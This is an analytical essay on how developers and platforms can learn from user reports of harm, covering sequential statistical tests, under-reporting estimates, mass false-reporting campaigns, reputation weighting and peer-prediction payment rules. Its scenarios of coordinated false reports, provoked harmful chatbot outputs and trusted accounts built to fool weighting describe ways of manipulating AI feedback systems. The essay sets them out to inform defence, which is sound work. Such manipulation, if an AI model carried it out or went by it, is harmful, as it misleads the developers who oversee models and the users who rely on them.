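*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) presents a statistical test for finding groups that a system harms more than others. The administrator needs to know each group's share of the system's users, and compares it with the group's share of the reports.

Suppose women over 65 make up 10% of a chatbot's users, and the administrator chooses a tolerance, β, of 2. The null hypothesis, which the test can reject, is that these women file no more than 20% of the reports. In general, if s is a group's share of users and r is its share of reports, the null hypothesis is that r ≤ βs.

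The administrator would like to check after every report to act quickly. But if she repeats an ordinary significance test after each report and stops at the first significant result, she may well raise a false alarm when nothing is wrong, because each extra test is another chance for a fluke.

One of the tests that Dai, Gradu and colleagues propose avoids this by treating the reports as a series of bets. The administrator starts with an imaginary $1 for each group. After each report, she multiplies that group's money by

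1 + λ(x − βs)

where x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't. The size of the bet, λ, is between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts it using earlier reports. If λ stays at 1 in the example, the money grows by a factor of 1.8 whenever a woman over 65 files a report and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 whenever anyone else does. If these women file exactly 20% of reports, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so she can't expect to make a profit. If they file half of them, the money grows by about 20% per report.

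She raises an alarm when a group's money reaches the number of groups divided by the false-alarm probability she is willing to accept. With 29 groups and a 10% probability, that is $290. If the null hypothesis is true for a group, the chance of its money growing from $1 to $290 is at most 1 in 290, however long she keeps going. The chance of any false alarm across the 29 groups is therefore at most 10%. If women over 65 really file half the reports, she will typically need about 31 reports to detect the pattern. If she tested only that group, the threshold would drop to $10 and she would need about 13.

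The basic version assumes that each report is an independent draw from the same pool. The sleep specialist's many comments would violate that assumption, so the administrator should count each person at most once.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They used 29 groups defined by age and sex, a 10% false-alarm probability and values of β from 2 to 3. In every case, men aged 18 to 29 were the first group to trigger an alarm, after 34 to 111 reports. With β at 2, the betting test needed 61 reports and would have raised the alarm on 23 March 2021. Researchers did not confirm that young men were most at risk until later studies.

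Dai, Gradu and colleagues knew in hindsight which side effect to test for. In early 2021, an administrator would have needed another clue, such as the individual cases that doctors were starting to publish. A chatbot developer has a harder problem, since it may not know which failures or which groups of users to look at. Clustering reports can suggest candidates, but the developer should test them on new reports, not the ones used to find them.

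### When some people report more than others

The false-alarm guarantee is about who files reports, not who suffers harm. Suppose a chatbot fails in 5% of conversations in both English and Spanish, and that each language accounts for 100,000 conversations:

| | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of failures reported | 4% | 2% |
| Reports | 200 | 100 |

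English speakers seem to get service twice as bad, although the failure rates are equal. Collecting more reports doesn't help, because 2,000 reports against 1,000 make the same wrong conclusion look more certain. If the failure rate in Spanish then doubles to 10%, each group will file 200 reports and the chatbot will seem to treat them equally.

The sequential test would eventually flag English speakers if β were 1.2, since they are half of the users and file two thirds of the reports. This wouldn't count as a false alarm, because they are over-represented among the reports. To draw a conclusion about harm, the administrator also needs an upper limit, b, on the group's reporting rate per harmful event, relative to the average for all users. The group's risk is then at least β/b times the average. English speakers report 4% of failures and the average is 3%, so b is 1.33 and their risk is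 at least 0.9 times the average, which is not evidence of extra harm. An administrator who assumed that everyone reports equally would set b at 1 and wrongly conclude that their risk was at least 20% above average.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues explored this with data on mortgage applications that three large US lenders had refused. They simulated complaints and looked for groups in which lenders refused financially healthy applicants unusually often. In one simulation, people with worse finances were more likely to complain. The fastest version of the test, with β at 1.6, then raised an alarm after an average of 271 complaints, but the groups it flagged had a true risk only 5% above average. The betting test took 1,688 complaints and found groups with a risk 71% above average, but it still requires an assumption about who complains.

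Real reporting rates can differ by more than a factor of two. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* compared health records in Valencia, Spain, with reports to the regional safety centre. The centre received reports for about 28% of the cases of this rare nerve disorder that followed vaccination. The study cites earlier research that found rates from 12% to 64%, depending on the vaccine. A gap that large could make one vaccine seem more than five times as dangerous as another with the same risk. The researchers suggest that publicity about side effects made people more likely to report them. News coverage of chatbot delusions could affect reports about chatbots in the same way.

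Changes to the reporting system can also alter the reporting rate. In October 2026 the US health department announced a plan that includes reimbursing doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Scott argues that the payments will increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rise, because nobody verifies the claims. Paying for reports could still uncover real cases that busy doctors would otherwise not report, but it would make reports from before and after the change hard to compare. An AI developer would have the same problem if it introduced a reward for reports in the same week as a new model.

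### Estimating the missing reports

City governments have the same difficulty, because a neighbourhood with few complaints may have few problems or few people who complain. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, distinguish the two using repeated reports of the same problem. The first report shows that a fallen tree exists. The researchers count further reports until the city inspects the tree or a fixed period ends. If ten trees receive 40 further reports over a combined 200 days, the rate is 0.2 reports per tree per day. The first report of a newly fallen tree would therefore take about five days on average, assuming that people report independently and at a steady rate.

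They estimated that the average wait for hazardous trees of similar size, condition and risk in New York was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. They say the method doesn't easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in an apartment. Most chatbot failures are private in the same way. The method might work for an AI-generated summary that a search engine shows to everyone, but not for advice in one person's chat.

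In *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023) estimated under-reporting without repeated reports by using the fact that floods tend to affect adjacent areas. If nobody reports a flood in one area but people report floods in all the neighbouring areas, that area probably flooded too. Using reports from three storms in New York, they estimated that the reporting rate was 24% higher for white residents than for Black residents.

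The researchers had no record of where floods had occurred, so they checked whether their model could predict later reports. A version with unequal reporting rates did about as well as one that assumed equal rates, yet inspectors would go to different neighbourhoods depending on which was used. Accuracy in predicting reports is therefore a poor way to choose between them. In simulations, where the researchers knew where floods had occurred, the version with unequal rates was clearly better at finding unreported floods.

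A developer could try something similar by treating conversations on the same subject as neighbours. If English speakers report bad advice about a drug, Spanish speakers who asked about it may have received bad advice too. But the model may perform differently in the two languages, which is what the developer wants to find out. Agostini and colleagues also assume no reports are false. That is reasonable for reports of flooded streets but not for complaints about chatbots, most of which could be mistaken even if users are careful.

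For common failures, a developer can measure the failure rate more directly by having reviewers judge a random sample of conversations from each group, including ones that nobody reported. If 5% of conversations contain a failure, a sample of 2,000 gives the rate to within about one percentage point, provided the reviewers are accurate. The developer can then compare that rate with the number of valid reports to estimate what share of failures each group reports. This requires reviewers to read private conversations whose users never asked for a review. The method is also much less useful for rare harms. At the 0.076% rate in the earlier example, a sample of 2,000 would contain only one or two cases.

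## False and coordinated reporting on online platforms

The methods for estimating missing reports assume that people report what they saw, but some people on social media use the report button to silence others. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term *mass reporting* for coordinated abuse of its reporting systems to get accounts or content wrongly taken down.

In late 2021 Meta removed a network in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. Gleicher writes in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report* that the network's members sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against their targets, mostly from authentic and duplicate accounts. Many also ran fake accounts that impersonated a target, then reported the real account as the impostor. Gleicher doesn't say who organised the network. Earlier that year Meta had removed a separate Vietnamese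 group, E47, which mobilised its members to report posts they disliked, according to VOI's *Facebook Removes Network Of Accounts Used To Report Posts From Anti-government Activists*.

Some people file false reports for money. Meta sued Idriss Qibaa in February 2025 for selling a service that disabled other people's Instagram accounts. According to 404 Media's *Meta Sues Alleged Violent Extortionist For Holding Instagram Accounts Hostage*, Meta alleges that he did this just by submitting fake reports, and that Instagram disabled the accounts the same day. Qibaa had said on a podcast that more than 200 people paid him every month to keep their accounts, and that he made over $600,000 a month, though he was advertising his service and may have inflated these figures.

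The most recent cases are harder to interpret because some of the attacks did not use false reports. In January 2026 the Independent Journalists' Association of Serbia recorded at least 12 coordinated attacks on the Instagram accounts of independent media. ARTICLE 19's *Serbia* describes two photojournalists whose accounts Instagram suspended after dozens of fake profiles filed false reports. Some other attackers instead sent an account thousands of fake followers, and Meta's software suspended it for unusual activity.

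In Albania, dozens of accounts covering a protest movement disappeared or lost features in the summer of 2026. *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution*, by the campaign group Repro Uncensored, reports that most had received repeated copyright complaints, sometimes several within minutes, and that one complainant admitted taking $1,800 in cryptocurrency to bring down several accounts. NUNS's *Meta must urgently clarify recent restrictions affecting media and public-interest accounts* reports that Meta acknowledged removing some accounts by mistake but didn't disclose how many or why. The European Federation of Journalists' *Social media platforms must protect media and public-interest accounts from coordinated manipulation* warns that no verified evidence identifies the attackers or ties all the cases to one operation.

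Nobody outside the platforms can tell from these cases how common mass reporting is. Meta says it has reported takedowns of more than 200 networks since 2017, but that total also includes influence operations, espionage and organised harassment. *The weaponization of platform governance* (Meisner, 2023) draws on in-depth interviews with creators who had been through such attacks. The interviews show what happens to victims, who often have few ways to get help from the platform afterwards, but they can't be used to estimate how common the attacks are.

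### Why false reports succeed

The simplest target for false reports is a system that acts automatically once enough people have reported something. In the running example, an output flagged by three independent readers is harmful 97% of the time, so a developer might reasonably hide any output with three flags. Suppose one person uses three accounts to flag 100 harmless outputs. The developer then sees about 475 outputs with three flags, of which only 365, or 77%, are harmful.

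Raising the threshold from three flags to ten would mainly hurt honest users. The attacker would need seven more accounts, but if one in 50 people who notice a failure reports it, about 500 people would have to notice before the developer received ten honest reports, compared with 150 for three.

Mass false reporting can work even on a platform that ignores the number of reports. Suppose the platform reviews every report separately, and a reviewer wrongly upholds a complaint about a harmless post 2% of the time. With 100 false reports and independent reviews, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The attacker can also report different posts and allege different kinds of violation. According to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), Meta automatically disables accounts that reach a threshold of "strikes", which are based on violations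 it has found rather than on the number of reports. A false report could add a strike if a reviewer upheld it.

Repetition may also explain why the same company can act on false reports and ignore true ones. A professional false reporter can keep filing reports until the company acts on one, while a fraud victim is likely to report once and give up. The U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *DLCA v Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that a 2023 internal document estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them. According to the complaint, Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports.

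When appeals are slow, a wrong decision is more valuable to the attacker. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, received more than 750 public comments on account bans. Many came from people who said they couldn't appeal, or that software seemed to have decided their appeal too. Constantin (2026) also found in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that banned users can often appeal only to more AI. The Serbian outlets got their accounts back after contacting Meta's support team directly.

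A wrongful suspension can do harm even if the platform corrects it quickly. On 17 October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of its day of action. Meta blamed its own security systems, so this isn't a case of false reporting, but an attacker could want the same result. According to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests by June. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than people. That average doesn't measure how well they handle deliberate deception, and an attacker who finds a complaint that fools a model can probably use it again.

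### Who is reporting, and why

Paid and state-directed campaigns leave traces that a platform can look for, such as accounts that share a device or that always report the same people. Once the platform finds the organiser, it can remove the whole network or sue, as Meta did with Qibaa.

Pile-ons can also form without an organiser. Someone posts a screenshot, thousands of strangers are outraged, and many of them report the output without looking any further. Their reports come from real people but, like Ben's copies of Ana's flags, contain little independent information. Punishing these users would be a mistake, since a pile-on can be right. Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery, for example, spread through social media. It makes more sense to treat the surge as one report and have someone examine the output promptly.

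Sincere partisans are the hardest to deal with, because they may coordinate openly and believe every report they file. *Call the (Bot-)Police* describes Instagram users who see themselves as custodians of authenticity and work together to flag suspected bots, which can harm other users. Checking for fake or duplicate accounts doesn't help, because these users are real, separate people. They also share the same bias, so getting reports from more of them doesn't make the result more reliable. A platform needs either a reviewer with a clear written standard or some evidence that people outside the group agree. Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers rate notes about misleading posts, uses the second approach, although raters can coordinate there too.

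An earlier version of Meta's rules banned anyone from misusing its reporting systems "to harass others". The current version, in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, bans using inauthentic accounts for this purpose. Much of the Vietnamese network used authentic accounts, so it is less clear that the rule would cover them today, though Meta's general description of mass reporting still doesn't require fake accounts.

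### Motives for false reports about AI

A false report on social media is usually an attack on a person, but a chatbot's answer has no author to silence, so some of these motives don't apply to it. They still apply to things that people build with AI. For example, OpenAI may restrict a custom GPT after a report, and a rival or an extortionist could try to exploit that as Qibaa allegedly exploited Instagram's rules. This and the three scenarios below are inferences from how the reporting systems work.

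If a government or company wanted a chatbot to stop discussing a corruption case, its supporters could ask about the case and report accurate answers as false or defamatory. Even a tiny minority of users could file most of the reports on a subject that few people discuss. If 1,000 conversations a day concern the case and 1% of them lead to a report, the developer gets ten reports a day. Fifty supporters filing one report each would raise that day's total to 60. A developer that groups similar complaints would see a new, fast-growing cluster and might make the model more cautious about the subject for all users.

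A company could also plausibly arrange complaints about a competitor's model to harm that competitor, much as someone could rig votes on Chatbot Arena. The complaints would probably do more harm if the company sent them to a regulator or charity, because the competitor can check any it receives against its conversation logs.

Users could also use ratings to protest, for example by pressing thumbs-down on every answer from a new model because the developer retired their favourite. The closest documented case is outside AI. bne IntelliNews' *Albanian police investigate alleged campaign of fake one-star reviews targeting government-linked businesses* reports that in July 2026 police were looking into alleged coordinated one-star reviews of businesses, including a seafood restaurant whose owner had criticised the protesters. If the allegation is true, the restaurant's one-star ratings reflected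 its owner's politics rather than the quality of its food. A developer may want to know that its users are angry, but it shouldn't conclude from protest ratings that the new model's answers are wrong.

Attackers can also produce the evidence themselves when they report an AI system, an option they lack on social media. Someone can coax a chatbot into a harmful answer and report the complete, genuine transcript. The report is true, but it is weak evidence of what ordinary users encounter. The developer would need to read the whole conversation, or search its logs for similar answers to users who weren't trying to get them.

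### Limits, duplicates and penalties

A rate limit caps how many reports one account can file. With a limit of five a day, sending 1,000 reports in a day takes 200 accounts. The limit stops a lone abuser, but a large network like the Vietnamese one can spread its reports across its members. It also restricts the most diligent reporters, such as the doctor who left 151 comments on an AI scribe. Counting each person once, as in the sequential test, limits their influence without discarding their reports.

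Duplicate detection combines reports about the same item, so that 100 complaints lead to one review. In the earlier calculation, this cuts the chance of a wrongful removal from 87% back to 2%. It works well for a photograph that everybody sees. With a chatbot, 100 accounts can generate 100 slightly different answers and report each one, so the developer has to recognise that the complaints concern the same behaviour. A rate limit works only while the company knows which reports come from the same account, so the company has to apply it before removing user IDs.

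Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act creates *trusted flaggers*, organisations whose notices about illegal content a platform must handle first and without undue delay. The platform can still disagree with a notice. A national regulator awards the status. According to *Trusted flaggers*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, applicants have to show expertise in detecting illegal content, independence from the platforms, and diligent, accurate and objective work.

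Albania shows the danger of acting quickly on reports without such vetting. CEETV reports that technology experts told BIRN, a network of investigative journalists, that copyright complaints may trigger faster action than some other reports, which makes them attractive for abuse. Under *Article 22*, trusted flaggers who submit many imprecise or poorly supported notices can lose their status, but the regulator must hear their side first. In 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on awarding, suspending and revoking the status, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*.

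A suicide-prevention charity or a poisons centre could play this role for chatbots. Priority handling might have helped the researchers who reported 20 harmful answers to OpenAI and received one reply. But such organisations would know only about their own conversations with chatbots and those that people brought to them, so they would add expertise but not much coverage.

For everyone else, Article 23 requires a platform to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded notices, and then to stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. This can deter someone who wants to keep their only account, but a person with 200 disposable accounts can use each one once, and none will count as a frequent offender. Articles 22 and 23 apply to "online platforms", so it isn't clear that they cover ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a search engine. OpenAI's own warning about notices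 also uses the phrase "manifestly unfounded".

### Weighting reporters by their record

A developer can also give more weight to people whose earlier reports were correct. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to do this when users flag false news. Each day the platform sends a few items to an expert, removes those the expert calls fake, and uses the verdicts to learn how reliable each user is.

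The method tracks two numbers for each user: the chance that she flags an item if it is fake, and the chance that she leaves it alone if it is genuine. Call the first one θ. If the expert has identified some fake items that she saw, and she flagged *a* of them and missed *b*, the update rule is

new belief about θ ∝ old belief about θ × θᵃ × (1 − θ)ᵇ

The platform updates the second number in the same way, using counts of the genuine items she left alone and those she wrongly flagged. If the platform initially considers every value of θ equally likely, its average estimate after the update is (a + 1) / (a + b + 2).

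Suppose staff have checked 18 harmful and 18 harmless outputs that a reader saw, and she was right about 17 of each. Both estimates are then 18/20, or 0.9, so her flag multiplies the odds of harm by 0.9/0.1 = 9, as in the running example. Someone with no record has estimates of 0.5 and 0.5, so his flag multiplies the odds by 1. Flags from three new accounts therefore leave an output's probability of harm at its starting 5%. The drawback of this protection is that flags from three honest newcomers have no effect either.

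If the platform always relied on its current best estimates of users' accuracy, it could keep checking items flagged by users it already knew and never discover that someone else was highly accurate. Tschiatschek and colleagues' algorithm, Detective, therefore draws a random plausible value for each user's accuracy every day and acts as if it were true. The values drawn for users with short records vary widely, so the expert sometimes checks items selected because of their flags. In a simplified setting, the average daily loss from not knowing users' true accuracy provably shrinks towards zero with this method, whereas it may never shrink if the platform uses its best estimates.

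The experiments with Detective used a real Facebook friendship network of 4,039 people, but simulated the news and the flags. Some users were right 90% of the time, some 50% and some 10%. Detective did almost as well as an ideal algorithm that was given the list of fake items, and it still worked when most users were spammers. A version that treated all users as equally reliable got worse as the number of spammers grew.

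That resistance to spammers is weak evidence that the algorithm would resist a real attacker, who would behave normally most of the time. A user who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, because the algorithm learns to count her flags as evidence against what they report, so each flag divides the odds that it is correct by 9.

The method also uses people who saw an item and didn't flag it, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. A developer can partly get around this by using only the flags that staff have reviewed. If staff uphold 450 of a user's flags and reject 950, the odds that her flag is right are 450 to 950. Dividing by the starting odds of 1 to 19 gives 9 again. But the starting odds have to match her own conversations. Someone who asks difficult medical questions will see more failures than average, so using the average starting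 odds would make her look more reliable than she is.

A bigger weakness is that the method treats each user's accuracy as fixed. Suppose an attacker builds the 17-out-of-18 record on three accounts, then uses all three to flag one harmless output to get it removed. The developer calculates a 97% chance of harm. If staff discover the mistake, each account's record on harmless outputs drops to 17 out of 19, and its flag now multiplies the odds by 6.3 instead of 9. If the three accounts then falsely flag another harmless output, the developer still calculates 93%. The figure falls to 86% after a second discovery and 79% after a third. This failure follows from the formula, but the simulations didn't include users who changed their behaviour.

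Building a good reporting record can be easy. An attacker can report only blatant failures, including ones she has provoked, and then lie about a subject where the truth is hard to check. She might also steal an account that already has a good record. Some people who wrote to the Oversight Board said strangers had taken over their accounts.

Giving recent reports more weight would make the attacker's accounts lose influence faster after a lie, but it would also let them recover faster. Capping the weight of any one user's flags would force the attacker to build more accounts. Before a decision with serious consequences, such as a rollback, the developer can have staff check the reported outputs, however good the reporters' records are. Staff would then use those records only to decide which reports to read first, so false reports from trusted accounts could get a harmless answer reviewed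 sooner but wouldn't trigger a rollback on their own.

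## Peer prediction: scoring reporters against one another

Tracking reporters' records works only if staff check some of their reports. Peer prediction does without those checks by scoring readers against one another.

Peer prediction requires at least two people to judge the same output, so it can't rely on ordinary thumbs-down clicks. It is better suited to a panel like the one described earlier, provided its members report a verdict on every answer, including those they consider fine. The readers below belong to such a panel. As before, they are right 90% of the time, and 5% of outputs are harmful.

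### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule, *output agreement*, gives a reader one point when her verdict matches another reader's and none otherwise. Two honest readers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. But honest readers say "fine" to 86% of outputs, so a reader who says "fine" to everything agrees with an honest partner 86% of the time. In the uninformative equilibrium, where both readers always say "fine", they agree every time.

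The rule fails because harm is rare. With readers this accurate, more than 10% of outputs must be harmful before someone who sees apparent harm should expect an honest partner to flag it too. Above 10%, honesty becomes an equilibrium, but reporters still score higher if they all always say "fine".

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), which introduced peer prediction, gives the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If eBay paid her for agreeing with the next buyer, she would keep quiet about the problem. A developer that paid users for agreeing with each other would likewise discourage reports of rare failures, which it is least likely to find by itself.

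### Paying for a forecast

Miller and colleagues pay for the accuracy of a forecast instead. The reader gives only her verdict. The developer turns it into a forecast of whether a second reader will flag the same output, using the probabilities worked out earlier: 36% if the first reader flagged it and 10% if she said "fine". When the second reader's verdict arrives, the developer scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. With the quadratic rule, the payment is

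1 − (g(r) − x)²

where r is the first reader's report, g(r) is the forecast it leads to, and x is 1 if the second reader flags the output and 0 if not.

Suppose her partner is honest. If the output looked harmful to her, flagging it makes the forecast match her own belief and earns her 0.77 on average, while saying "fine" lowers the forecast to 10% and earns her 0.71. If the output looked fine to her, she earns 0.91 for saying so and 0.84 for flagging it. Honesty earns more in both cases, even though a reader who flags an output expects her partner to disagree most of the time. She doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as she trusts the developer's forecasts and expects her partner to be honest.

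The method depends on what Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*, which means that different signals lead to different beliefs about the partner's signal. In this example, lying lowers her score by an average of (0.357 − 0.105)² = 0.064 points, whichever way she lies. If the two forecasts were equal, lying would not change her average score.

Any strictly proper scoring rule makes honesty an equilibrium here. Miller and colleagues see little reason to prefer one over another, but they advise against the logarithmic rule when some outcomes are unlikely. That rule pays the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, so small errors in forecasting a rare event can change the payment a lot, which is a reason to avoid the rule for rare harms.

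Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone always says "fine", each reader earns 0.99 per output, compared with 0.89 when everyone is honest. Always flagging is also an equilibrium, but earns each reader only 0.59. Choosing a different scoring rule won't solve this. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings that covers two readers answering one yes-or-no question. If a rule asks only for their verdicts and makes honesty an equilibrium, some uninformative equilibrium always earns them more.

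The incentive to read is also weak. A reporter who says "fine" without reading the output loses an average of only 0.009 points per output if her partner is honest, because her answer differs from an honest one on 14% of outputs.

### What the developer has to know

To calculate the forecasts, the developer must know how common each kind of output is and how often each kind gives readers each impression. The basic method also assumes that all readers share this knowledge and make mistakes independently. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past ratings. That is reasonable for films or restaurants, but a developer may most want reports just after releasing a new model, when the past ratings describe the old one.

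If the developer's figures are wrong, the scoring can reward readers for lying. Suppose a pharmacist on the panel reviews answers to simple questions about common drugs, and knows that only 1% of them are harmful. When she sees apparent harm, she thinks there is a 17% chance that a second reader will flag the answer. The developer assumes a 5% base rate, so it will forecast a 36% chance of a second flag if she flags the answer and 10% if she doesn't. Her belief is closer to 10%, so she expects to earn more by hiding what she saw. The same goes for anyone who thinks the base rate is below about 2%.

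Miller and colleagues' solution is to let readers state their own beliefs about the base rate, preferably before they see the output. But this makes the form harder to fill in, and Shnayder and colleagues point out that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

A reader might also gain from lying. Miller and colleagues suggest multiplying all the payments by a constant until honesty is worth more than that gain. In the example, a lie loses the reader only 0.064 points, so if someone stands to gain $5 from a false report, each point has to be worth at least $78. The payment for a single report would then vary by up to $62. This might be affordable for a small panel, but it won't deter a company that stands to gain thousands of dollars by sabotaging a competitor.

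### Subtracting the agreement expected anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, deal with the uninformative equilibria by having each reader judge several outputs. Suppose Ana and Ben both judge output 1, Ana also judges output 2, and Ben also judges output 3. Ana earns a point if she and Ben agree on output 1, but loses a point if her verdict on output 2 matches his on output 3. Outputs 2 and 3 are unrelated, so a match there reflects only how often Ana and Ben use each answer.

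If both reporters always say "fine", they agree on output 1 and also match across outputs 2 and 3, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0. If they are honest, they agree on the shared output 82% of the time. Across different outputs, both say "fine" with probability 0.86 × 0.86 and both flag with probability 0.14 × 0.14, so they match 75.9% of the time. Their average score is therefore 0.82 − 0.759 = 0.061.

The average points per output under the three rules are:

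| | Both honest | She always says "fine", partner honest | Both always say "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Original peer prediction | 0.887 | 0.878 | 0.989 |
| Multi-task rule | 0.061 | 0 | 0 |

Only the multi-task rule gives readers their highest reward when everyone is honest. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, even if readers differ in accuracy or change strategy from one output to the next. The developer doesn't need to know the base rate or anyone's accuracy, as long as readers do better than chance.

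One other strategy scores as well as honesty. If every reader flags what looks fine and approves what looks harmful, they agree just as often as honest readers do. But this takes coordination and gains them nothing, and a reader who does it alone among honest readers averages −0.061. Dasgupta and Ghosh also proved that honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each output has some probability, however small, of reaching a trusted reader who is honest and more accurate than chance. The developer doesn't have to know who that reader is.

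The proofs assume that readers can't tell outputs apart in advance or guess which ones the developer will use for the penalty. They also assume that readers have no easier way to coordinate than by judging quality, though in practice they might all base their reports on something superficial, such as an answer's length.

### How thin the margin is

The average score for honest readers under the multi-task rule is

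2(2a − 1)²h(1 − h)

where a is their accuracy and h is the share of outputs that are harmful. (The formula printed in Dasgupta and Ghosh's paper lacks the 2.) With a = 0.9 and h = 0.05, this gives the 0.061 above. It shrinks quickly as the task gets harder. At 55% accuracy, the figure cited earlier for medical trainees looking for false AI statements, the average is 0.001. It is also about 0.001 for readers with 90% accuracy if only 0.076% of outputs are harmful, the rate of severe reality distortion in the Claude study.

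If reading an output takes ten cents' worth of effort, a point has to be worth at least $1.64 in the running example to justify reading it, and about $103 for the harm with a 0.076% base rate. In the second case, a reader could gain or lose $103 on a single output, mostly by luck.

Luck affects scores a lot, even in the running example. An honest reader's score on any one output is 1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.57. If she judges 20 outputs, she has roughly a one-in-four chance of finishing below zero, which is worse than if she had said "fine" every time. She would have to judge about 360 outputs for her expected average to be two standard errors above zero, so a developer shouldn't dismiss a panel member because of a few bad scores.

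The developer can widen the margin by changing which outputs the panel sees. If users have already flagged half of those outputs and the rest are unreported, about 19% of the total will be harmful, and the average honest score triples to 0.19. The calculation assumes that the panel's mistakes are independent of the original users' mistakes. If the same thing misleads them all, the panel will score well for agreeing on the wrong answer.

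### More than two possible answers

A reporting form may need more options than "harmful" and "fine". It might offer "fine", "minor problem" and "serious problem". Readers often agree that there is a problem but disagree about whether it is minor or serious. The multi-task rule counts "minor" and "serious" as a disagreement, so readers can earn more by calling every problem serious.

Shnayder and colleagues' solution, the *correlated agreement* mechanism, starts by asking which pairs of answers occur together more often than chance. The *delta matrix* records this. For answers i and j, its entry is

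Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)

where P(i, j) is the probability that one reader's signal is i and the other's is j on the same output, and P(i) and P(j) are the overall frequencies of those signals. Suppose each reader sees 60% of outputs as fine, 25% as having a minor problem and 15% as having a serious one. If both see a serious problem in 6% of outputs, the entry is 0.06 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0375. A full matrix might look like this:

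| | Fine | Minor | Serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.14 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Minor | −0.07 | 0.0375 | 0.0325 |
| Serious | −0.07 | 0.0325 | 0.0375 |

If only identical answers count as agreement, honest readers score the sum of the diagonal, 0.215. If they all report every problem as serious, this adds the two entries of 0.0325 and raises their score to 0.28. Correlated agreement counts any pair with a positive entry as a match, both when rewarding agreement on a shared output and when subtracting agreement across different outputs. Honest readers then also score 0.28, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

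Shnayder and colleagues call this property *informed truthfulness*. When everyone reports honestly, they are paid at least as much on average as under any other combination of strategies, and strictly more than under any combination in which someone's answers don't depend on what they saw. *Strong truthfulness* is a stricter property, which requires honesty by everyone to pay strictly more than every other combination except those in which everyone swaps the labels in the same way.

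In this example, "minor" and "serious" have the same pattern of positive and negative entries, so the mechanism treats them as the same answer. A reader who reports every problem as serious earns as much as one who distinguishes between them. The mechanism therefore gives readers an incentive to look for problems, but not to say how bad they are. A scale with four or five levels can avoid this if each level correlates positively with a different set of neighbouring levels.

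Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer grades on 104 questions from a large online course platform. The simpler rule, which counts only identical answers, is strongly truthful if one student's grade makes every different grade less likely from a second student. That condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more. In roughly half of all the questions, no two grades had the same pattern of correlations, so correlated agreement could tell them apart. AI harm also varies in severity, so a developer should expect similar problems.

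The developer needs only the signs of the matrix, and with many outputs it can estimate them from the reports. Shnayder and colleagues split the outputs into two halves and score each half with a matrix estimated from the other, so that nobody's report on an output affects the matrix used to score it. But estimating the matrix from reports is risky. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, tested this approach in a system where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. One participant reversed its contributions and made the model worse, yet correlated agreement still gave it the full reward. Counting only identical reports as matches reduced that participant's reward. For a simple "harmful" or "fine" form, the developer already knows which answers should match, so it has no reason to estimate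 the signs from the reports.

### What no payment rule can separate

A better scoring rule can't always make up for what the developer doesn't know. In *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) asked when a rule can make honesty strictly the best response to honest partners in every situation the developer considers possible. They focused on rules that score each answer separately, as nearly all known multi-task rules do.

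Their answer depends on what a reader expects her partner to say. For any given frequency of the partner's answers, the developer must be able to divide the reader's possible beliefs into regions, one for each honest answer. Suppose it knows only the signs in the delta matrix above. Seeing either a minor or a serious problem makes a reader think her partner is more likely to say "minor" or "serious", and less likely to say "fine". A reader who saw a minor problem could therefore hold any belief that a reader who saw a serious problem could hold in a different situation with the same signs, and vice versa. The regions overlap completely, so no rule of this kind can give both readers a strict incentive to be honest. The developer needs to know more about the probabilities, or change the categories.

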